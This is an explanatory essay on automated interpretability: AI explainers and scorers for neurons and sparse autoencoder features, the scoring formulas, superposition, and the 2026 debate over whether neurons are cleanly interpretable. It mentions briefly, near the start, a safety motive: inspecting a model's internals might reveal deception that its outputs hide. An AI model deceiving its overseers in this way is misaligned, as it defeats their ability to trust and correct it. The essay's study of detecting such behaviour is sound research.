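# The limits of automated interpretability for large AI models

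## How AI-written explanations of model parts are made and scored

Automated interpretability uses one AI model to explain the parts inside another. Any part that gets its own explanation is called a *unit*. Units are small, either single artificial neurons or directions that a second network has identified. An explainer model receives records of when a unit is active and writes a short description in ordinary language, such as "responds to legal terms". A scorer model then tries to predict the unit's activity on other text using only that description. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the description's score.

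The best-known version of the method is in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). Researchers had until then mostly inspected neurons by hand, which is impractical for a network with tens of billions of parameters. OpenAI also gave a safety motive when it announced the work, saying that a look inside a model might reveal deception that its outputs may not. Researchers still disagree about whether explanations of parts, however many, can amount to an understanding of a very large model, and much of the disagreement is about how they make and test the explanations.

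### Tokens, neurons and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Most such models are transformers, and the description below follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then reads from that vector, computes something and adds the result back in. The sum of the original vector and everything the layers so far have added is called the token's residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

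Layers alternate between two types. An attention layer moves information from one token's stream to another's, and this is how a word early in a sentence can affect the prediction at the end of it. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately, and its hidden elements are the neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a fixed non-linear function:

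activation = f(w · x)

Here x is the residual stream at that token, w is the neuron's list of weights, and the result is the neuron's activation, a single number. The layer multiplies a second fixed vector by this activation and adds the product to the stream. In their survey of the field, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive.

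An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. GPT-2 XL, for example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 MLP layers.

A neuron seems convenient to explain because it gives one number per token. A researcher can run a lot of text through the model, list the tokens where the number is high, and look for what they have in common.

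### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The inputs that activate a neuron often have nothing in common. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a subtle shared property and found none; the neuron responds separately to whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Polysemantic neurons like this one also make the connections between neurons harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

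The same essay offered a reason why such neurons form. In one layer of InceptionV1, a single neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no pure car neuron, and the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, because a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same place.

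In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) turned the suggestion into a general hypothesis that a network represents each concept (they write "feature") as a direction in the space of activations, and stores more concepts than the space has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Using these almost perpendicular directions causes interference: when one concept is present, others appear to be slightly present too. If each concept is sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, two overlapping concepts seldom occur together and the interference does little harm.

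They demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. The input was a list of n made-up concepts, each of them zero most of the time. The network had to squeeze the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and together with a negative b it can remove small amounts of interference. When the concepts were dense, the network kept the m most important ones and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the concepts sparser, the network began to store extra ones, at first in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions and then in more elaborate arrangements. A version without the ReLU never stored extra concepts. Superposition therefore happens in at least these trained networks, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks.

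The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes two ideas that are easy to confuse. Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in neurons. For example, the post cites Geva and colleagues, who in 2020 found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Superposition is a hypothesis about how models store information. It would explain this observation, and it can also hold in the residual stream, which has no neurons.

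### How a sparse autoencoder finds other units

If concepts are directions and each is rarely active, it should be possible to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that attempts this. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs on the internal vectors of two small open models from the Pythia family. For each vector x, the autoencoder computes

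c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₖfₖ

The vectors f₁ to fₖ are the rows of M and make up the dictionary. Each number in c gives the strength with which one dictionary entry is present in x, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from those entries. The dictionary has more entries than x has dimensions. With a stream of 512 dimensions, as in the smaller Pythia model, and a ratio of two, it has 1,024. Training adjusts M and b to make the following loss small:

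loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₖ|)

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second penalizes the total strength of the active entries, which drives most entries to zero, and the constant α sets the size of the penalty. Later autoencoders are far larger. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used dictionaries of up to 262,000 entries, of which fewer than 60 are active on a given token.

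Each entry in the dictionary is a learned feature. The loss does not reward features for being meaningful, so it is a rather surprising empirical finding that many of them look meaningful. One feature found by Cunningham and colleagues fires mostly on apostrophes, but not on all of them, because other features in the same dictionary fire on the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't".

A learned feature, like a neuron, has one activation per token, so automated interpretability can use the same procedure to write and score explanations for both.

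### Explain, simulate, score

Bills and colleagues applied their procedure to every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, using GPT-4 both to write the explanations and to score them. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), Bills's team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data through the model and recorded each neuron's activation on each token. For each neuron, they then took the five excerpts containing its highest activations. Class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), *Automated Interpretability*, instead give 50,000 excerpts and the top 20 for each neuron.

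The explainer received these excerpts as a list with one token per line, each followed by the neuron's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. A few worked examples came before the list. The explainer had to write a short phrase describing what the neuron seemed to respond to.

Then came the test. The scorer, which Bills and colleagues call the simulator, received the explanation and some excerpts that had played no part in writing it. It did not receive the activations. For every token it had to predict how strongly a neuron fitting the explanation would fire. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s, where ā and s̄ are their averages:

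r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

A score of 1 means the two lists rise and fall in exact proportion, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relation.

For example, a hypothetical neuron might have real activations of (0, 0, 8, 0, 2) on the five tokens "The old dog buried bones", responding strongly to "dog" and weakly to "bones". If the explainer writes "words for pets", the scorer might predict (0, 0, 10, 0, 0). Both lists average 2. The real activations differ from their average by (−2, −2, 6, −2, 0) and the simulated ones by (−2, −2, 8, −2, −2). The products of the paired differences add up to 60, and the squared differences add up to 48 for the real activations and 80 for the simulated ones. The score is 60 / √(48 × 80), or about 0.97.

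The score of 0.97 is nearly perfect, even though the scorer completely missed the response to "bones", because the strong activation dominates the sum. The absolute size of the predictions doesn't matter, so predicting 5 on "dog" instead of 10 would have given the same score. Putting the 10 on "old" would have lowered it to about −0.32. Negative scores also occur in practice. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, the second learned feature was described as "actions performed by a subject or object" and scored −0.11, while the third, for the letter W and words that begin with it, scored 0.55.

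The score also depends on the choice of test excerpts. Most neurons rarely fire, so a few random excerpts may contain almost no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also computed a "top-and-random" score, using a mix of random excerpts and those where the neuron fires most strongly. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), the published score for a neuron is based on ten excerpts, five of each kind.

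Correlation was the affordable choice. Atkinson and Feucht describe a second measure from the same paper, ablation scoring, as its gold standard. Ablation usually means switching a unit off to see what changes. Here the researchers overwrite the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model runs, and compare the model's output probabilities with the normal ones:

ablation score = 1 − (output change with simulated activations) / (output change with the neuron fixed at its average)

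Each change is an average of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The score is 1 if the simulated activations do as well as the real ones and 0 if they do no better than a constant. Ablation scoring needs extra runs of the model for every neuron, and Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation after finding that it tracked the ablation score reasonably well.

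OpenAI acknowledged that "the vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly. Of the 307,200 neurons, it reported just over 1,000 with explanations that scored at least 0.8, while Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6%. OpenAI also said that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht give an average top-and-random score of 0.147 for layer 10. Scores fell in deeper layers, and they fell sharply when OpenAI tried the method on larger models, even though the method is meant for large models.

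These figures are from 2023, for a model that was already old, and some of the weakness came from details of the procedure. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. They also rose slowly as explainers became more capable. The list format takes about four times as many tokens as the plain text and is hard for a human to follow, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with the ordinary text followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens. This raised the average simulation score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 when the weaker GPT-3.5 was the explainer, but made no significant difference with GPT-4.

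Another of the team's experiments suggested that the neurons themselves were part of the problem, because other directions in the model were easier to explain. Bills and colleagues started from random directions in layer 10 and alternated between having GPT-4 explain the direction and adjusting the direction to better fit the simulated activations. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons. Sparse autoencoders later produced large numbers of such directions, and scoring became the bottleneck.

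### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer must make a prediction for every token. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proposed two tests in which the scorer only answers yes or no, and Paulo and colleagues developed them further.

In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides whether each one activates the unit. A prompt from Paulo and colleagues contains the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", followed by five short passages. The right answer is 1 for a passage about the Patriots' tight end Rob Gronkowski and 0 for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

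In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the explanation. With the same football explanation, marking "tight end" is correct, but marking "about" and "men" in a passage about line coaches is not. EleutherAI made the incorrect passages by taking text in which the unit fires and marking randomly chosen tokens where it does not.

For detection, EleutherAI sorted each unit's activations into ten bands from weakest to strongest, drew five passages from each band, and added 20 random passages in which the unit is silent. With 50 passages of one type and 20 of the other, plain accuracy misleads, because a scorer that always answers yes is right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore used balanced accuracy:

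balanced accuracy = ½ × ( TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP) )

TP is the number of activating passages the scorer gets right, and FN is the number it gets wrong. TN and FP are the same counts for non-activating passages. In fuzzing, correctly marked passages replace the activating ones, and incorrectly marked passages replace the non-activating ones. The formula averages the success rates on the two types, so the scorer that always answers yes gets 0.5. A scorer that gets 40 of the 50 activating passages and 18 of the 20 non-activating passages right has a balanced accuracy of (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85. Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages of each type, so their plain and balanced accuracy are equal.

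A score on this scale means little without a baseline. For learned features from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, Paulo and colleagues report median scores of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Explanations randomly assigned to the wrong features had a median of 0.51 on both.

The saving is easiest to see in tokens. These are Paulo and colleagues' estimates for scoring one unit on 100 passages:

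| Test | Tokens read by the scorer | Tokens written by the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 |
| Simulation, whole passage at once | 104,900 | 5 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 |

The cheaper form of simulation takes its predictions from the probabilities the scorer assigns to the tokens in its prompt. The companies that sell access to the best closed models do not provide these probabilities, so the last row is the realistic comparison for anyone relying on such a model. Yes-or-no questions are also easier than simulation, so smaller and faster models can answer them reliably.

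Cost was one reason for the change. Another was that simulation scoring can reward explanations that are too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a learned feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" is too broad because it catches every real case (high recall) but also many false ones (low precision). "*Stop* after *don't*" is too narrow because it misses "stop" after "won't", so it has high precision but low recall. A scorer using the broad explanation could mark every "stop" and still earn a high simulation score, since the usual test passages contain few uses of "stop" that don't activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues add that a learned feature is off on nearly all text, so most of the prediction task is telling on from off. In their view, an explanation should work as a classifier that separates activating from non-activating passages.

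The tests' scores are correlated, but the tests are not interchangeable. Across 800 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. One feature, explained as web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. It is easy to recognise that a marked web address fits the explanation, but simulation requires predicting which parts of the address activate the feature. Another explanation, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, because it identifies the right tokens but does little to narrow down which passages activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test.

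EleutherAI's method also writes explanations differently from the 2023 one. The explainer receives 40 passages of 32 tokens as ordinary text, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed after each passage. The passages come from the whole range of activation strengths, because explanations written only from the strongest examples tended to miss the weaker ones. EleutherAI distributes the procedure as a software library, Delphi, which *Automating interpretability with agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls "the current standard" for labelling learned features.

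### What full understanding would demand

Running this procedure on every unit of a very large model would let us understand the model only if the explanations were also correct for text beyond the passages used to test them. Each unit would have to respond to what its explanation names, wherever that occurs, and to little else. OpenAI warned in 2023 that even high-scoring explanations might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe a correlation without the mechanism behind it.

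The catalogue would also have to be complete. Explanations of most units do little to help a safety team rule out a behaviour that could depend on the others. Some units may have no short explanation, because they respond to many things or to something people have no word for. With sparse autoencoders, the rebuilt vector x̂ never quite equals x, and whatever the difference contains gets no explanation because it belongs to no learned feature.

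Together, the explanations would also have to account for what the model does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might cause later layers to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. "Fires on full stops" is correct in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to follow the neuron's output into the units that use it, and so describe a circuit, which is a set of connected units that carry out one computation. OpenAI said it eventually aimed to explain whole circuits automatically. In October 2025, Feldhus and Kopf still listed this as an open challenge.

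## The case that nearly every part can be explained

OpenAI's scores in 2023 may have been low because the procedure was too weak or because the neurons really were tangled. Nick Cammarata, who started that project and had earlier co-written *Zoom In*, long blamed the neurons, but he changed his mind in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers can now understand most neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder, in models of up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata uses "clean" to mean that the things sharing a neuron share it for an understandable reason, not that every neuron has a single job.

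The essay, about 26,000 words long, spread quickly. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised the essay and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's interview with Cammarata. Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

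He works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, discusses one of them, a research agent that costs $1,000 a month, in an interview in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. So the company stands to gain if people believe that neurons are readable, and most of the evidence below comes from its staff.

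Cammarata describes two approaches to interpretability. In the first, researchers study the network directly by looking at neurons and circuits, watching data flow through them, and testing explanations by experiment. In the second, they assume that the network contains a list of hidden features and design ever better methods of extracting them, such as sparse autoencoders. The field began with the first approach and moved to the second because of superposition. If a network packs unrelated concepts into a neuron merely because they rarely occur together, it could have packed them in many other ways about equally well, so the neuron's contents reveal almost nothing. Researchers would then have to undo the packing before they could study anything. The case for moving to extraction therefore depends largely on how strong the evidence for superposition in real networks was.

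### Two famous examples, reread

The best-known polysemantic neuron is the one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues, including Cammarata, looked for a property common to both and found none. Cammarata now thinks they share a V shape.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese report on the essay, describes how Cammarata's team re-examined the neuron. The older method was feature visualization, in which an algorithm adjusts an image step by step until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. Because InceptionV1's training pictures include many cats and dogs, the algorithm adds whiskers and fur as a shortcut, even when the neuron does not represent animals. The team constrained the algorithm to follow the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked for the images that suppress the neuron most. Pointed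 fox faces, flames, the tapering fronts of cars and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat excite the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

"V shape" is a loose description, and a determined researcher could probably find some shape in common between many pairs of objects. The images that suppress the neuron make the description easier to check. A round-faced cat should excite a cat detector but have little effect on a V-shape detector, or even suppress it.

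The other example is the circuit used to introduce the idea of superposition, in which a car signal seemed to spread over several dog neurons. It was the only such circuit in *Zoom In* and, Cammarata writes, the only one he ever saw. If the network stored "car" in that combination of neurons, later neurons would have to read it back out, and he reports that none do. According to Gao, his team used AI agents to trace the circuit and cut connections in it. The supposed dog neurons turned out to detect an object that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. The car signal passes through them because cars can also face the camera, and it then continues into separate circuits for classifying cars and dogs. The neurons had looked like dog neurons because the training pictures contain far more dogs than cars, which made the synthetic images look more like dogs.

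If both reinterpretations are right, the original evidence no longer supports superposition in a real network. The hypothesis could still be true, since Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in their toy networks.

### Recursive generalization

Many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated, and Cammarata proposes recursive generalization as an alternative to superposition to explain why. In this account, a neuron comes to respond to new things during training by building on what it already detects, and each addition can lead to more. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron would find a pair of letters and a seemingly unrelated phrase, and would call the neuron polysemantic.

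Gao illustrates the idea with a longer chain, which starts with a neuron that responds to rapeseed flowers. Its responses extend to other yellow things because of their colour, to round things because of their shape, and to dogs in flower fields because of the setting, until it ends up responding to broccoli.

Superposition and recursive generalization both allow one neuron to respond to several things. Under superposition, the concepts need only be unlikely to occur together, so a neuron that detects apostrophes could also come to detect cats. Under recursive generalization, each new response is close to something the neuron already detects. The training history can show which process occurred, but the finished neuron can't, because almost any two things can be connected through enough intermediate steps, as with rapeseed and broccoli. The idea of recursive generalization first appeared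 in a 2021 paper that Cammarata co-wrote, before he had watched neurons develop during training. He has since retrained InceptionV1 in its original form and followed the least legible neurons he could find. He reports that their new responses were reasonable and close to what they already detected.

This helps a researcher who wants to know why a neuron behaves as it does more than it helps an automated explainer that has to write one short phrase. "The letters *iy*" describes where the neuron started but doesn't cover "do it yourself", and "do-it-yourself projects" covers that phrase but not the letters. An explanation of the whole neuron has to list all the branches, and the explainer can list only those that appear in its input.

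### InceptionV1, retrained

The essay's closest thing to a controlled experiment is a new version of InceptionV1. When researchers first studied the network, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata kept the model size and training data the same but retrained it with architectural improvements that the field has since adopted to help deep layers learn. He says 99–100% of the last-layer neurons in the retrained network are easily interpretable. Gao reports a similar figure for the last layer of newer image models such as ConvNeXt.

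The result is hard to reconcile with the usual account, in which a network uses superposition because it runs out of neurons. The new version has no more room than the old one, yet the mess disappeared. Cammarata concludes that the original design made the late layers overflow, an ordinary failure of learning, and that weak tools made these layers look even worse.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, the smallest versions should have the most jumbled neurons. He found instead that their neurons cover broader concepts. A small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one has many neurons for specific cars.

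"Easily interpretable" is Cammarata's own judgement, though he has put the network online for others to browse. The network is an image classifier, which has far less to represent than a language model. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that superposition explains InceptionV1, but extending that doubt to language models would require separate evidence.

### What the 90% figure counts

The main estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have a single main function, though many of these also have minor offshoots. About 7% do two related things, and he does not yet understand the last 2–4%.

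A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In the older models described above, negative activations hardly matter. Many newer models, Qwen's included, use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the residual stream x:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),  where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The lists g and u are two separate sets of weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers, so the first factor works as a gate that is either open or nearly closed. Four combinations of signs are possible, as these made-up readings show:

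| g · x (gate) | u · x | Activation | Pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 | positive |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 | negative |
| −4 | 3 | −0.2 | negative |
| −4 | −3 | 0.2 | positive |

When the gate is open, the two poles are equally strong and have opposite effects, because the layer adds the neuron's output vector to the stream for one and subtracts it for the other. Explaining them separately is reasonable, but it also makes the total look better, because a neuron with an unrelated function for each sign counts as two poles with one function each. Each pole also combines cases where the gate is open with cases where it is nearly closed. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting such neurons, reports that a neuron sometimes does quite different things across the four combinations of sign and gate state.

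The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. In a footnote, Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly on stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. An auditor who counts only strong activations would say the neuron responds to one subject, while one who also counts weak activations would say it responds to several related subjects. When Cammarata looked more closely at smaller samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

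An auditor can keep activations above some fraction of the neuron's maximum, or keep a fixed percentile of tokens. Suppose the *Titanic* comes up on one token in 100,000. The top 1% of tokens then includes 999 unrelated tokens for each one about the ship, and the neuron will seem to respond to many unrelated things. Cutting at half the maximum would leave only the ship. Cammarata opposes standardizing the choice across neurons and would rather trust each neuron's natural range. Tools can also miss real patterns. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations occurred just before the word "boat", which the tool could not detect because it was given only the preceding text.

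He says he included the number because early reviewers felt lost without one. He doesn't "think much in interpretability hangs on" where exactly to draw the boundaries of "one thing".

The 90% cannot be compared directly with the results of 2023, when about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons were interpretable by OpenAI's most generous measure. OpenAI tested whether a scorer could predict activations from a phrase, while the audit tested whether a pole has one main job. A neuron can have one main job and still have no phrase that predicts its activations well. The explainers, the tools and the models under study had also changed.

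### Three tests on a larger model

A few weeks later, Goodfire published measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), of which Cammarata is also an author. The paper begins with three ways neurons could fail as a basis for interpretation. Individual neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, so that only groups or directions are meaningful. They might take extreme values on inputs too varied for any short description. Or no description might be precise enough to predict when and how strongly they fire.

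The team tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes the first test. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. The team kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which is low when the model gives the actual next token a high probability, rose by 2.9%.

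In a hypothetical model with a loss of 2.0, a 2.9% increase in loss would lower the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to about 12.8%. This damage is small on average, but it could be larger on a few tokens.

The test means that weak activations do little, which matters for the dispute about thresholds. It does not mean that the model could do without 92% of its neurons, because the selection changes from token to token. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If that is right, an explanation can leave out most of the weak activations that make a neuron look messy, because they have little effect on the model.

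The researchers did not alter the shared expert, which processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included. The test also covered only one model. In its own tests on 23 open models, inneratom-ai found that larger models within a family need more neurons per token, though a smaller share.

For the second test, Tigges and colleagues traced the circuit around a neuron each time it fired, which consists of the earlier neurons that drove it and the later ones that used its output. They worked out what each circuit computes and grouped similar circuits into modes. Most neurons have either a single mode or one that accounts for vastly more of the effect than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. In neurons where several modes matter, the team found only a few.

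The researchers define a neuron's modes by function and treat similarity between the texts that activate it as secondary. They point out that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one takes to be a single concept, and that responses which look unrelated may serve the same computation. The approach would help with OpenAI's full-stop neuron, because the later neurons would show which of its two possible effects it has. However, a neuron can have a single mode even when the texts that activate it look unrelated, so having one mode does not mean having one topic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also judge neurons by what they contribute to the output.

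In the third test, agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions in ordinary language, which the team used in three ways:

- A judge model took a detection test and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, although even a 5% error rate can produce many false alarms for a neuron that rarely fires.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's activations token by token in the range where it fires strongly. The researchers switched the neuron off, measured the damage, and then put the simulated activations in its place. This recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored. If switching a neuron off did 10 units of damage and at best 8 of them could be restored, the simulation would restore about 5.8.
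- A model wrote new text to make the neuron fire, and the neurons fired more strongly than they had anywhere in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is well above the median of 0.74 that Paulo and colleagues found for detection, but they used other models and a simpler explainer, so the comparison does not show that neurons are easier to explain than learned features. The 73% comes from a more demanding test. Like the 2023 ablation score, it requires a description good enough to stand in for the neuron while the model runs. The record-breaking text shows that a description identifies something that drives the neuron, even outside the passages it was based on, but it cannot reveal what the description leaves out. For example, a page about Colorado could set a record even if the description omitted the neuron's response to tornadoes.

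Tigges and colleagues claim that a neuron's important firings serve a small set of functions, which a short description can capture. They do not claim that every neuron means one thing, and they write that some are "genuinely polysemantic". The model depends more on stronger firings, which can also be described more precisely. Cammarata, in the MIT Technology Review interview, also said that some people had taken his essay too far, that it does not offer a full solution, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

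Some support comes from outside Goodfire. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and used them to trace circuits. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects on theoretical grounds that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that the stream has a much greater need to compress information, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

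"Nearly every part" in this argument means nearly every MLP neuron, but a transformer also has attention layers and a residual stream, neither of which is made of neurons. Even Goodfire's Balsam, in the Cognitive Revolution interview, regards MLPs as fairly tractable already but expects researchers to need different tools for attention and for the residual stream. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire texts, testingthewaters (2026) points out that it is also not known how far the results apply to the leading companies' closed models.

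### Explanations from agents that experiment

The argument depends partly on the explainers, not only on the neurons. The explainers of 2023 and 2024 wrote each description in a single pass from a fixed set of passages. An explainer of that kind can detect that a unit fires on "stop" after "don't", but unlike an agent, it cannot then test "stop" after "never".

*Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) applies this to learned features that were hard to explain with earlier methods. An agent forms a hypothesis about a feature, writes new sequences to test it, observes the activations, revises the explanation and repeats the process. These explanations gave 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than current methods. The agents also explained some features that had seemed opaque to the researchers. One of these fires on tokens that represent conceptual parallelism, a pattern that is easy to miss in a list of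 passages because the words and topics vary.

The researchers conclude that many units may have seemed unexplainable only because nobody had experimented on them, and they raise their estimate of how many features people can ultimately understand. Critics of automated interpretability often infer from low scores that units can't be explained, and this result weakens that inference. A low score for a one-shot explanation is mainly evidence about that explanation, and perhaps the explainer, rather than the unit. But after a gain of 7.7% on difficult features, many could still be unexplainable, and we can't estimate how many from a few striking successes.

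*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) also finds gains from revision. Its agent, FeatureExplainer, starts with a one-shot explanation and refines it over several rounds. The researchers then ranked all the versions on seven measures. A refined version came first for about 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, although the last figure is based on only 60 features. These percentages somewhat overstate the gains, because one original competes against several revisions. If there were three revisions, all no better than the original, one of them would still come first 75% of the time by chance. The ranking also only compares versions with each other, so the top one may still be a poor explanation.

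Experiments can also show that a single label is inadequate for a feature. FeatureExplainer's refinement loop sometimes detects this. Some features respond to more than one distinct pattern, so the agent in *SAGE* (2025) tests and refines several explanations of a feature at once.

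## The case that short descriptions of parts cannot explain a large model

Goodfire measured how well descriptions fit neurons. A sceptic can accept the results and still deny that any number of such descriptions would explain the model.

### Whether a large model can be put into words

In March 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it was giving less priority to sparse autoencoders. A month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for more work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model, and predicted an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied that the whole effort rests on a false assumption. They doubt that anyone can compress the terabytes of weights behind a large model's behaviour into a description short enough for a person to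 grasp.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are surely right that a complete description of a large model can't be short. One reason is that a description of k bits can distinguish at most 2ᵏ models. A 100-word paragraph has about 5,000 bits and a terabyte of weights has 8 trillion, so almost all possible settings of the weights have no description much shorter than the weights. Trained weights are not random, and a regular object can have a short description even if it is huge (a few lines of code can generate a million digits of pi). But a language model also stores many separate facts. Knowing one minor politician's birthplace barely helps you predict another's, so no short text can contain them all.

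Automated interpretability aims instead for a very long list of short descriptions. For GPT-2 XL, describing each of the 307,200 neurons in 15 words would take 4.6 million words, the length of several dozen novels. The list would take up about 28 megabytes, compared with roughly 3 gigabytes for the weights. The compression argument doesn't rule out such a list. Like an encyclopedia, it would contain far more than anyone could learn, but each entry would still be readable.

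The argument does limit how exact the list can be. Each neuron in GPT-2 XL has 3,200 weights, half for reading from the residual stream and half for writing to it. At two bytes per weight, that is about 70 times as much data as a 15-word description. Only an experiment can show whether the missing information matters. Goodfire's simulations reversed 73% of the restorable damage from switching off a neuron, which gives one estimate of the loss. That test covered individual neurons, though, and the errors could add up if descriptions replaced all of them at once.

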